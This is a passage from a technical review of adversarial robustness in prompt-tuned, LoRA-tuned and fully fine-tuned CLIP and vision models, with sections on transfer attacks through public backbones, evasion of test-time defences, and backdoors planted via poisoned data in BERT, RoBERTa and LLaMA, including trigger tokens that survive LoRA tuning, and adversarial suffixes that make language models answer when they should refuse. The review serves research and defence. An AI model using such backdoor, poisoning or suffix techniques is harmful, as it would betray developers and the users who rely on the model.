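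*AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for encoders trained on all of ImageNet. The next table combines these with results from Liu and colleagues' paper. The averages for the nine other datasets, which both papers cover, are calculated from the published scores. The last row, also from Liu and colleagues, shows FAP after separate training on each task.

| Method | Trained part | Training data | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Nine others, clean | Nine others, robust |
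|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Image encoder | TinyImageNet | 34.9% | 18.9% | 33.9% | 21.1% |
| PMG-AFT | Image encoder | TinyImageNet | 36.1% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 23.1% |
| FARE | Image encoder | TinyImageNet | 48.8% | 14.0% | 46.6% | 17.8% |
| FAP | Prompts | ImageNet, few images per class | 55.2% | 22.3% | 48.2% | 24.1% |
| TeCoA | Image encoder | All of ImageNet | 63.5% | 41.3% | 48.6% | 31.4% |
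| PMG-AFT | Image encoder | All of ImageNet | 53.6% | 35.1% | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| AGFT | Image encoder | All of ImageNet | 60.1% | 45.0% | 53.3% | 38.4% |
| FAP | Prompts | 16 images per class of each task | 52.5% | 22.9% | 66.7% | 36.1% |

All the tests used a perturbation limit of 1/255 and between 10 and 100 PGD steps. Untuned CLIP scored almost the same on ImageNet in both papers (about 60% clean accuracy and 1.1% robust accuracy), so the results should be roughly comparable.

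Training TeCoA on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet more than doubled its robustness on ImageNet and added 10 points on the other datasets. It then beat FAP by 7 points on those datasets with about the same clean accuracy. However, FAP was trained on far fewer images. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 16 images per class amounted to 1.25% of ImageNet.

More data doesn't seem to close the gap between visual prompts and full fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues list 42.0% clean and 13.0% robust accuracy on other datasets for visual prompts trained with TeCoA's loss on 16 images per class. Training on all of ImageNet gave 46.6% clean and 25.2% robust accuracy. That is still about 6 points below TeCoA's fully tuned encoder, although the two averages cover slightly different datasets and use different numbers of attack steps.

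The last row of the table shows that few-shot prompts and zero-shot encoders serve different purposes. A developer with labelled images of the classes to be recognised can train prompts for those classes, whereas a zero-shot encoder has to work for classes it was never tuned on. On the nine datasets, AGFT's encoder was slightly more robust than prompts trained on each task, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

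The difference was largest on EuroSAT's satellite images, which are very different from ImageNet's photographs. FAP reached 81.7% clean and 39.7% robust accuracy after training on 16 EuroSAT images per class, but only 18.8% and 10.8% after training on ImageNet. AGFT's encoder, which was not tuned on EuroSAT, reached 25.1% and 16.3%. A fair comparison of prompts and full fine-tuning on such a task would require training both on the same labelled satellite images, and neither table includes results from such a test.

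### Softer targets in AGFT

AGFT changes what the image encoder learns to predict. TeCoA trains it to give the correct class a probability of 1 and all others 0. Cui and colleagues argue that this destroys useful information about how an image relates to the other descriptions. They use the original CLIP's probabilities $p_0$ on the clean image as the target instead, after making them less confident. Their formula divides CLIP's temperature by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which is the same as

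$$p^*(c \mid x) = \frac{p_0(c \mid x)^\gamma}{\sum_j p_0(j \mid x)^\gamma}.$$

If the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, $\gamma = 0.5$ changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the classes stays the same, but the tuned model is no longer trained to match the original's confidence. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the tuned model's probabilities on the attacked image. The true labels don't appear in the loss.

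PMG-AFT also uses the original model, but gives it the attacked image, which may distort its output. AGFT avoids this by computing the training target from the clean image.

Across 15 datasets including ImageNet, AGFT had 46.6% robust and 61.4% clean accuracy, compared with 41.7% and 59.2% for PMG-AFT and 38.5% and 56.9% for TeCoA. Untuned CLIP had 66.2% clean accuracy, so AGFT lost about half as much clean accuracy as TeCoA. AGFT and TeCoA train the same weights on the same images, but AGFT's robust accuracy was 8 points higher, a difference nearly as large as the gap between full fine-tuning and prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Comparing prompts or LoRA with TeCoA alone therefore understates what full fine-tuning can now achieve.

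### LoRA trained on a few examples

AdvCLIP-LoRA, the method of Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, applies rank-2 LoRA to the weight matrices of both encoders. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Change the perturbation $\delta$ to raise the average loss on the batch, and project it back inside the budget. Do this $m$ times.
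3. Update $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.

The published algorithm solves

$$\min_{A,B}\; \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(x+\delta,\, y;\, W_0+BA)\right].$$

The maximum here is taken outside the average over images, so all images share one perturbation, which carries over from batch to batch. Ordinary adversarial training takes the maximum inside the average, so each image gets its own perturbation. Sharing weakens the attack. If one perturbation makes the model misclassify only the first of two images and another only the second, sharing either one causes one error, while using each on its own image causes two. The tests attack each image separately, so if the code follows the published algorithm, the model is trained against a weaker attack than the one used to test it.

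Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss has size at most $\varepsilon$ within a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so that a single best attack exists and gradient steps find it. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption. A small gradient also doesn't show that the model is robust, only that further small updates would barely reduce the loss.

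The measured gains are large. The next table averages the paper's published ViT-B/16 scores over eight datasets. The PGD test used 20 steps and a budget the paper gives as 2, presumably 2/255.

| Training | Images per class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1 | 78.1% | 8.3% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, 1 attack step | 1 | 70.9% | 13.3% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, 6 attack steps | 1 | 63.2% | 20.1% |
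| Ordinary LoRA | 16 | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, 1 attack step | 16 | 84.5% | 39.0% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, 6 attack steps | 16 | 83.8% | 67.0% |

With one image per class, using six attack steps per update lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and raised robustness by 12 points. With 16 images per class, it lowered clean accuracy by about one point and raised robustness by 57 points.

On the same eight datasets, with 16 images per class and half the perturbation budget used for LoRA, FAP averages 39.2% robust and 69.9% clean accuracy in Liu and colleagues' results. LoRA's results are far better, but the two aren't directly comparable because FAP used the smaller ViT-B/32 and the attack on LoRA may have been weaker. The attack's strength is in doubt because ordinary LoRA kept 10% accuracy at 2/255, while untuned CLIP kept only 2.3% at 1/255 in Liu and colleagues' table.

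The 2025 version of *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* compares AdvCLIP-LoRA with adversarial prompts only in a figure, and takes the prompts' scores from another paper. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version makes the stronger claim that the method is more robust than prompt-tuning baselines on few-shot tasks, unseen classes and new datasets. This advantage is plausible because LoRA, unlike text prompts, can change how the image encoder responds to a perturbation. But beating prompts doesn't show that LoRA matches full adversarial fine-tuning. Testing that would require a comparison with a fully tuned encoder trained on the same 16 images per class.

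### Starting from a robust encoder

Developers can combine full fine-tuning with prompts. One group can retrain the image encoder and publish it, and others can then train prompts on top for their own tasks. According to Cui and colleagues, the method that searches for robust prompts made of real words also depends on a retrained encoder.

Full adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, but it has to be done only once and takes far less than pretraining. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally.

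LoRA on a robust CLIP encoder seems to be untested. AdvCLIP-LoRA starts from ordinary CLIP, so its small updates have to produce all the robustness that a TeCoA or FARE encoder would already have. In Hua and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with Swin, adversarially tuned LoRA was 9 points more robust when it started from a robust backbone, so a similar gain is likely in CLIP. Clean few-shot LoRA tuning on a robust encoder would be equally useful to test, since it would show how much of the encoder's robustness LoRA preserves.

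*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP adversarially from the start. In principle, this addresses Schlarmann and colleagues' first objection to TeCoA, because the encoder learns robust features from a huge variety of captions rather than from ImageNet's class names alone. It also takes much more compute than retraining a finished encoder, because every pretraining update that uses adversarial examples requires extra attack steps. Someone who only wants to train prompts or LoRA can leave that computation to whoever publishes the encoder, but the model still has to remain robust after tuning.

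## Attacks and backdoors that come through a public backbone

In image experiments, adversarial examples made using only the public backbone usually fool LoRA-tuned models more often than fully fine-tuned ones. LoRA also tends to preserve backdoors planted in the backbone before tuning, although it makes new ones harder to plant through the tuning data.

### Why examples built on the backbone transfer

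Suppose the attacker has the backbone's weights but doesn't know the tuned model's last layer, its classes or how the developer tuned it. Without a classifier, the attacker has no classification loss to maximise, but can still push an image's features as far as possible from where they started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; 1 - \cos\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big).$$

Here $g$ is the backbone, and an attacker can use PGD to search for the perturbation. The search has to start from a slightly altered image because the cosine is at its maximum on the clean image, where its gradient is zero.

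With linear probing, the tuned model computes exactly the features that the attacker has disturbed. With other methods, if the tuned backbone $g'$ differs from $g$ by at most $\tau$ on both the clean and the attacked image, the triangle inequality also gives a lower limit:

$$\|g'(x+\delta) - g'(x)\|_2 \;\ge\; \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 - 2\tau.$$

If the attack moves the backbone's features by 10 and $\tau$ is 2, the tuned model's features still move by at least 6. A tuned model that stays close to its backbone keeps the weaknesses of a standard backbone, just as it would keep the stability of a robust one.

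The change may still not affect the last layer's output, and a large LoRA update can make $\tau$ large, so experiments are needed to test whether attacks transfer in practice.

### Transfer to LoRA-tuned and fully tuned image models

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attacked models tuned from three versions of ViT-Base. One version, AugReg, was trained on labelled images, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were trained without labels. The tests covered full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer on ten image datasets.

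Their attack, DTA, compares the clean image $x$ with the attacked image $x'$ patch by patch. It minimises the average similarity after block $k$,

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \cos\big(g^k(x)_t,\, g^k(x')_t\big),$$

where $g^k(x)_t$ is the vector for patch $t$ and $T$ is the set of patches. The most vulnerable blocks differ between backbones (the earliest for MAE, the middle ones for DINO and the last ones for AugReg), so the attack searches for them:

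1. Attack the first block, and stop if the average similarity falls below 0.25.
2. Otherwise, attack blocks 4 to 12 together.
3. Pick the four blocks with the lowest similarity and attack only those, starting again from the clean image with random noise added.

The perturbation budget was 10/255. Zheng and colleagues count every misclassified attacked image as a successful attack, even if the model would have misclassified it without the attack, so their measure is listed in the table as an error rate. PAP is an older attack that adds the same perturbation to every image.

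| Attack | Backbone | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| DTA | MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DTA | DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| DTA | Average | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| PAP | AugReg | 34.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| PAP | MAE | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| PAP | DINO | 23.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| PAP | Average | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |

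DTA is too strong to separate the methods well. Under this attack, most of the models did little better than random guessing, which would be wrong about 96% of the time on these ten datasets. LoRA's two-point disadvantage comes almost entirely from the DINO backbone on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, the error rate was 37.1% with full fine-tuning and 78.0% with LoRA. On the other eight datasets, the two methods differed by an average of 0.7 points with DINO.

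Under PAP, the average error rate was 12.5 points higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Some of that gap may come from errors on clean images.

The attacker doesn't even need to know what kind of task the tuned model performs. DTA also lowered an object detector's mean average precision from 51.5 to 35.6 and a segmentation model's overlap score from 48.1 to 15.5.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked models tuned from XCiT, an image transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet at 8/255. Error rates stayed below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. LoRA's error rate was almost 10 points higher than full fine-tuning's, although the two methods had similar clean accuracy.

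This result is compatible with Hua and colleagues' finding that LoRA usually preserved more of a robust backbone's robustness than full fine-tuning, because their attacker had the tuned model's weights. An attacker with only the backbone exploits its remaining weaknesses, which a LoRA-tuned model is more likely to share. Full fine-tuning can therefore make a model harder to attack through the backbone even when it makes the model easier to attack with its own weights.

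In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference. They tuned three backbones on ImageNet, either fully or with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. They then attacked the original backbones with 50 PGD steps and tested the resulting images on the tuned models. The "features" attack uses only the backbone, while the "classifier" attack also uses a linear layer trained on top of it. The table gives accuracy on images from ten ImageNet classes.

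| Backbone | Attack | Linear probing | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | Features | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | Features | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| DINOv2 | Classifier | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Classifier | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Classifier | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gave almost no protection. Under the classifier attack, its accuracy was within a point of that of linear probing, where the attacker had the complete model. Full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks, but the tuned models had no adversarial training, so an attacker with their weights could probably still fool them.

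Full fine-tuning gave far less protection in Zheng and colleagues' experiments than in Pulfer and colleagues'. Pulfer and colleagues used smaller perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 2.5/255, and their attack didn't search for the most vulnerable blocks. They also tuned on ImageNet, which is much larger than most of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, so full fine-tuning may have moved the features further from the backbone's. A developer can't assume that full fine-tuning will block a stronger transfer attack.

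A more direct defence is adversarial training on transferred examples. Zheng and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with DTA examples at 4/255 and tested at 10/255. Accuracy was 87.8% to 94.5% under DTA, depending on the backbone, and 89.1% to 96.4% on clean images. They did not test these models against an attacker who has access to the tuned weights.

### Attacking the backbone or a tuned copy

An attacker could also tune a copy of the backbone in the way the developer probably did, then attack that copy. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They trained 352 models from 21 public backbones, most of them convolutional, on four image datasets. For some models they updated every weight, and for the others they trained only one or three new classification layers on a frozen backbone. They then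 used models from the same backbone to attack each other, in about 20,000 combinations.

Knowing whether the developer had updated every weight helped the attacker most, followed by knowing which dataset the developer had used. Knowing the number of new layers helped least. Attacks built on tuned copies transferred well to models with a frozen backbone and much less well to fully tuned ones.

Attacking the backbone's features directly worked better than attacking almost any of the tuned copies, and it worked on both kinds of model. In another test with one ResNet-50 backbone, the attacker's copies matched their targets in everything except the batch size (the number of images per weight update). Even so, attacks made with these copies were on average no better than attacks made with the backbone alone. This may be because an attack on a tuned copy is aimed at that copy's class boundaries,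 which may lie elsewhere in the target, while the backbone attack moves the features as far as it can.

The success of the backbone attack against fully tuned models conflicts with Pulfer and colleagues' results. This may be partly because Arakelyan and colleagues also count errors the model would have made without an attack. For the five backbones pretrained to colour black-and-white photographs, average error rates were 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Guessing would give 90% and 99%, so some of these models may never have learned the task.

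They also report that the backbone attack beats Square Attack, a strong attack that only queries the model. But they allowed Square Attack just 10 queries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack, so an attacker who can query the model freely might do much better. The study didn't include LoRA, adapters or prompts, so its evidence on frozen backbones comes only from models with new classification layers.

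### Adversarial suffixes and a LoRA trained as a defence

Language models face a similar threat from adversarial suffixes, strings added to a request to make the model answer when it should refuse. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *TrapSuffix* that suffixes built on three base models never worked on LoRA-adapted versions of the same models.

Du and colleagues trained their LoRA specifically as a defence against such suffixes, so their result doesn't show that ordinary LoRA tuning blocks transfer. Like the LoRA that failed to protect Pulfer and colleagues' image models, theirs had rank 8 and changed the query and value matrices. The different outcome probably has more to do with the training objective than with LoRA itself, though the models and attacks also differed. Separating these effects would require testing the same suffixes on a LoRA trained only for an ordinary task.

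### Poisoned tuning data

Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data. In untargeted poisoning, they corrupt training examples to make the model less accurate overall. In a backdoor attack, they teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and to behave normally otherwise.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared rank-8 LoRA with full fine-tuning of BERT-large on six GLUE tasks, training each model five times. To plant a backdoor, they added a short string of punctuation to some training texts and gave all those texts the same label. For untargeted poisoning, they flipped randomly chosen labels.

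LoRA was more resistant to the backdoor than full fine-tuning. It did up to 30% better on tasks such as SST-2 and QQP, and about equally well on CoLA. With flipped labels, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning. The difference was small on SST-2 and larger on QNLI and QQP, and it grew as more labels were flipped.

Raising the rank made LoRA more resistant to flipped labels but less resistant to backdoors. On SST-2, accuracy with flipped labels fell clearly when the rank was below 16. But the low-rank models used a learning rate of 0.00003, while the high-rank and fully tuned models used 0.000003, so some of the apparent effect of rank may come from the learning rate.

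Liang and colleagues explain the backdoor result with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the model's output on another. If $a$ and $a'$ are a layer's input vectors for two examples, the layer's weights directly contribute $a^\top a'$ to the kernel in full fine-tuning and $a^\top A^\top A a'$ in LoRA at the start of training. The difference is

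$$a^\top (A^\top A - I)\, a'.$$

For a rank-8 LoRA adapter on a layer with 1,024 inputs, $A^\top A$ is zero in 1,016 directions and, with LoRA's usual starting values, about 1/3 in the other eight. One poisoned example therefore has less influence on the model's other predictions than it would under full fine-tuning, which could make a trigger harder to learn.

The theory explains less than it seems to and is weaker evidence than the experiments. It treats the kernel as constant, although $A$ changes during training, and a higher learning rate can make up for the smaller values in the eight remaining directions. Its main theorem also suggests that LoRA should be less sensitive to any change in the training data, including flipped labels, but LoRA did worse with flipped labels. Liang and colleagues explain this result with a separate, informal argument that a model with so few directions is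 too simple to cope with noisy labels.

### Backdoors already in the backbone

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied backdoors planted in the pretrained weights before the developer tunes them. They planted each one by fully fine-tuning a language model on a related dataset with 1,500 poisoned examples, until the trigger worked more than 95% of the time. They then tuned the model on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would.

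The two triggers were the rare token "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The table shows how often each trigger still produced the attacker's chosen label after clean tuning. CR is a set of customer reviews.

| Model and trigger | SST-2: full | SST-2: LoRA | CR: full | CR: LoRA | CoLA: full | CoLA: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, token | 77.6% | 99.7% | 43.2% | 92.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
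| BERT-large, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 27.7% | 84.2% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large, token | 13.8% | 99.7% | 46.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 20.3% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| LLaMA, token | 33.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor survived LoRA tuning almost intact. Full fine-tuning weakened it more than LoRA did in 15 of the 18 comparisons and equally in the other three, but full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors. On CoLA, the triggers still worked at least 98% of the time after full fine-tuning.

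Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails mainly because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, and that low rank is not the main cause. Consider a linear classifier with weights $W + s\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update and $s$ scales it. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$. For a triggered input of length 1, the pretrained weights can favour the attacker's class over the right one by at most $\|c\|\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, where the vector $c$ subtracts one class's score from the other's. If the update favours the right class by at least $\rho\|c\|\sigma_\Delta$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the right class wins whenever

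$$s > \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\rho\,\sigma_\Delta}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{pre}} = 20$, $\sigma_\Delta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.4$, $s$ would have to exceed 100. (The published threshold is lower because it also includes the backdoor's strength. But the paper assumes only a minimum for that strength, and the proof needs a maximum.)

In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values of the LoRA updates were far smaller than those of the pretrained weights. This is compatible with the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found, since a new direction can be stronger than most others in a matrix and still much weaker than the strongest. When Luong and Chen scaled up LLaMA's update after training, the backdoor stopped working once the scaling factor was large enough, but a factor of 128 also reduced clean accuracy.

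Some evidence supports the claim that low rank isn't decisive. On SST-2 with BERT and the token trigger, the backdoor worked 35.1% of the time after tuning with OLoRA, a variant of LoRA, compared with 77.6% after full fine-tuning. With the sentence trigger, however, OLoRA left the success rate at 100%.

Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. It randomly drops 10% of the pretrained weights at each training step, so that the update has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises overlap between the update and the pretrained weights' singular vectors, and after training it scales the update until its largest singular value equals that of the pretrained weights. The penalty is

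$$\|U^\top B\|_F^2 + \|AV\|_F^2,$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain the singular vectors. If they contain all the vectors of a square matrix, this equals $\|B\|_F^2 + \|A\|_F^2$ and penalises only the size of the update's two factors. To penalise overlap, the method would have to use only some of the vectors, such as the strongest.

For RoBERTa on SST-2, RoRA lowered the token trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 6.5% and the sentence trigger's from 87.1% to 17%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 96%. Dropping weights alone lowered the token trigger's success rate to 10.3%, but the sentence trigger's only to 65.7%. RoRA was less effective on CoLA, where the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time with BERT and 75% with RoBERTa.

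### Learning a backdoor and forgetting one

LoRA can be better than full fine-tuning at resisting backdoors and worse at removing them, because tuning has to preserve the backbone's behaviour to resist a backdoor but change it to remove one. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the backbone was clean and the backdoor was in the tuning data, whereas in Luong and Chen's, the backdoor was already in the backbone and tuning had to overwrite it. If LoRA changes the model's behaviour less than full fine-tuning does, it will tend to learn fewer new backdoors and erase fewer old ones.

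The results for flipped labels fit this explanation less well. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, although a method that changes the model less might be expected to memorise fewer wrong labels. LoRA's learning rate was ten times higher, which may have contributed.

A developer's choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on whether the backbone or the tuning data is less trustworthy. LoRA with a low rank is a reasonable choice when the backbone comes from a reliable source but strangers could have planted triggers in the data. If the backbone is suspect, full fine-tuning on trusted data is more likely to weaken a backdoor, but the CoLA results show that full fine-tuning can fail almost completely. Checking where the backbone came from is safer than relying on either method to clean it.

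## How far the attacks used in these studies can be trusted

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can miss a change within the budget that would have made the model answer wrongly. The same attack can therefore rank two models in the wrong order if it works better on one than on the other. Suppose the best possible attack would leave model A with 30% accuracy and model B with 10%. An attack that works well on A and badly on B might leave them with 35% and 45%, which would make B look more robust.

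Attacks on parameter-efficient models are easy to get wrong because these models consist of a public backbone and a small added part. An attack may compute its gradients through the backbone alone, in which case it attacks a different model from the one under test. The added part may also mask gradients, especially if it involves randomness or changes with each input.

### Attacks that leave out the prompt

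*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) measured how large the error can be. The study trained prompts for CIFAR-10 on an ordinary ViT-Base with two established methods, adversarial training and TRADES. The training attacks used the gradients of the frozen backbone, $\nabla_x L(f(x), y)$, which differ from those of the prompted model, $\nabla_x L(f(\theta_p, x), y)$, where $\theta_p$ is the prompt. The table compares the results when the test attack left out the prompt and when it included it.

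| Trained part | Training | Clean | FGSM, no prompt | PGD, no prompt | PGD with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts at the input | Adversarial | 93.2% | 78.9% | 87.6% | 1.2% |
| Prompts at the input | TRADES | 89.8% | 79.7% | 84.9% | 1.0% |
| Prompts at every layer, patch layer | Adversarial | 94.8% | 82.5% | 90.3% | 3.0% |
| Prompts at every layer, patch layer | TRADES | 92.6% | 85.9% | 89.7% | 3.2% |

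Before anyone included the prompt, single-step FGSM had already done more damage than ten-step PGD in every row. Eskandar and colleagues treat this warning sign as evidence of gradient masking.

That name doesn't quite fit, because the failed attack used another model's gradients. The prompted model's own gradients were fine, since PGD through it worked almost perfectly. FGSM's advantage also fits this explanation, because one large step often transfers between models better than many small ones. The "adaptive" attack that exposed the problem is just PGD on the complete tuned model, which Hua and colleagues' formula for adversarial tuning already requires.

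The adversarially trained prompts in the third row also failed against RayS, an attack that uses no gradients, only the class a model predicts. Their accuracy under this attack was 5.1%.

ADAPT, their own method, includes the prompt in the attack during training:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f(\theta_p, x), y) + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The second term is either the cross-entropy on the attacked image or the KL divergence between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. The second version is close to TRADES with the attack aimed at the right model. ADAPT trains 820,000 parameters, compared with 86 million in full fine-tuning. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

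| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 79.1% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| ADAPT, KL | 68.4% | 40.2% | 18.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, adversarial training | 82.4% | 53.4% | 34.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 84.0% | 54.2% | 36.5% |

ADAPT improves on a robust accuracy of 1% to 3%, but the roughly 40% that its abstract calls "competitive" was measured with PGD. That figure halves under AutoAttack, and full fine-tuning leads by at least 13 points under either attack. Training ADAPT also took longer, at 18 hours for 20 epochs compared with 11 to 13 hours for 40 epochs of full fine-tuning.

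On the other two datasets, the size of the gap depends on the attack. Full fine-tuning with TRADES leads the better version of ADAPT on Imagenette by 16 points under PGD and 2.5 under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 by 11 points and 2. I would not put much weight on the smaller gaps, because AutoAttack may not have run properly. It is supposed to be the stronger attack, but prompts trained with MART kept 15.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and only 12.1% under PGD. The paper also gives no perturbation budget, so its scores can't be compared with those of other studies.

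The position of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Robust accuracy under PGD was 18.3% with 96 prompt vectors at the first layer and 25.2% with eight at each of the 12 layers. Training the layer that turns image patches into vectors added another 11.5 points to the cross-entropy version with prompts at every layer.

### What AdvPT's attacker knew

AdvPT's high original scores for CLIP have a similar cause. Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker knows every weight of both encoders but does not know about the prompt tuning.

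AdvPT also trains its prompts on the same kind of attack that the PGD test uses, so the prompts can learn where that attack tends to move images of each class. An attacker who targets the learned class boundaries instead has no reason to move images there, which would explain why AdvPT did so much worse against Zhao and colleagues' fully informed attacker.

Another of the paper's results is even harder to believe as a measure of robustness. On the Flowers dataset, randomly rescaling each image before classification raised AdvPT's accuracy under attack from 37.4% to 87.5%, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 87.6% without rescaling. Rescaling is very unlikely to make a standard encoder almost immune to changes of 16/255. It more likely disrupted perturbations computed for the original image size, so an attack that included the rescaling would do much better.

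### Defences that adapt to each image

Test-time defences raise the same problem, because the model that classifies the image is no longer the one the attacker used. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, tune CLIP's prompts afresh for every test image, much as Yang and Liu's extra prefix does for batches of text:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and keep the tenth of all the views on which the model is most confident.
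2. Take one gradient step on the prompts, to make the average prediction on these views more confident and to bring each layer's activations closer to statistics stored from ImageNet.
3. Classify the image, then reset the prompts.

Changing the prompts at inference raised average accuracy under AutoAttack across 11 datasets from 17.2% to about 54% for one prompt design, with perturbations of up to 1/255. The attacker has the model's weights but alters the image before the prompts change, and apparently none of the main attacks accounts for that change.

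The scores suggest that the attacks miss the adaptation. With another prompt design, fixed prompts scored 41.4% on the pets dataset under PGD and 31.3% under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack. With adaptation, the scores were 68.7% under PGD and 69.1% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack no longer lowered the score more than PGD did, probably because both attacks targeted prompts that the model no longer used.

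Test-time counterattacks, from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, change the image instead of the prompts. They rely on an observation about images altered by PGD: a little random noise $n$ moves their features less than it moves those of clean images. The defence measures

$$\tau = \frac{\|g(x+n) - g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the image encoder. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, the defence treats the image as suspicious and perturbs it by up to 4/255, so as to move its features as far as possible from where they are.

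Across 16 datasets, counterattacks raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. They helped less on adversarially trained encoders, adding 2.5 points for TeCoA and 13.9 for FARE.

The attacker in these tests knows the model but not the counterattack that defends it at test time. The paper acknowledges that attacks designed for a test-time defence can defeat that defence. Its appendix outlines one that includes the counterattack in the gradient, but the paper reports no result for it.

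An attacker could also exploit the threshold by looking for perturbations that fool CLIP while keeping $\tau$ just above 0.2, so that the counterattack never starts. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05, few images triggered the defence and average robust accuracy was only 4.6%. Nobody seems to have tested whether an attacker can fool CLIP and keep $\tau$ above 0.2 at the same time, but trying it would take little effort.

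This kind of test has become normal for such defences. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls attacking plain CLIP, without the defence, the standard "white-box" setting, although that term usually means the attacker knows everything. It justifies this by assuming that attackers know the public model but not the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) makes the same assumption and reports a gain of 52 points. The assumption fits some attackers, but a score obtained this way shouldn't be compared with the worst-case score of an adversarially trained model.

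Independent tests of TAPT or the counterattacks using attacks designed to defeat them are hard to find. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes a related defence, acknowledges that existing test-time defences are vulnerable to such attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that these defences also degrade sharply as ordinary attacks get stronger, because their corrections suit only a narrow range of attack budgets.

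### The closed-loop result on ImageNet

The closed-loop prompts of Liu and colleagues have the most striking score. They are trained on ImageNet and keep 58.4% accuracy there under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, while FAP and two similar methods with fixed prompts keep about 22%.

The method freezes CLIP and trains two small networks. One turns the class descriptions into prompts for the image encoder, and the other uses the resulting image vector to adjust the text prompt for that image. The method does this for 32 random views of the image and averages the predictions, giving more weight to views that agree.

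Unlike the counterattack paper, this one states that its attacker knows the whole defence and attacks all of it. But the random views make each gradient noisy, so ordinary PGD may follow a poor direction. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random draws at every step. Liu and colleagues used it on only two datasets, Caltech101 and DTD (textures). The table compares those results with their main ones, all at 1/255. FAP has no random views, so ordinary PGD is a reasonable test for it.

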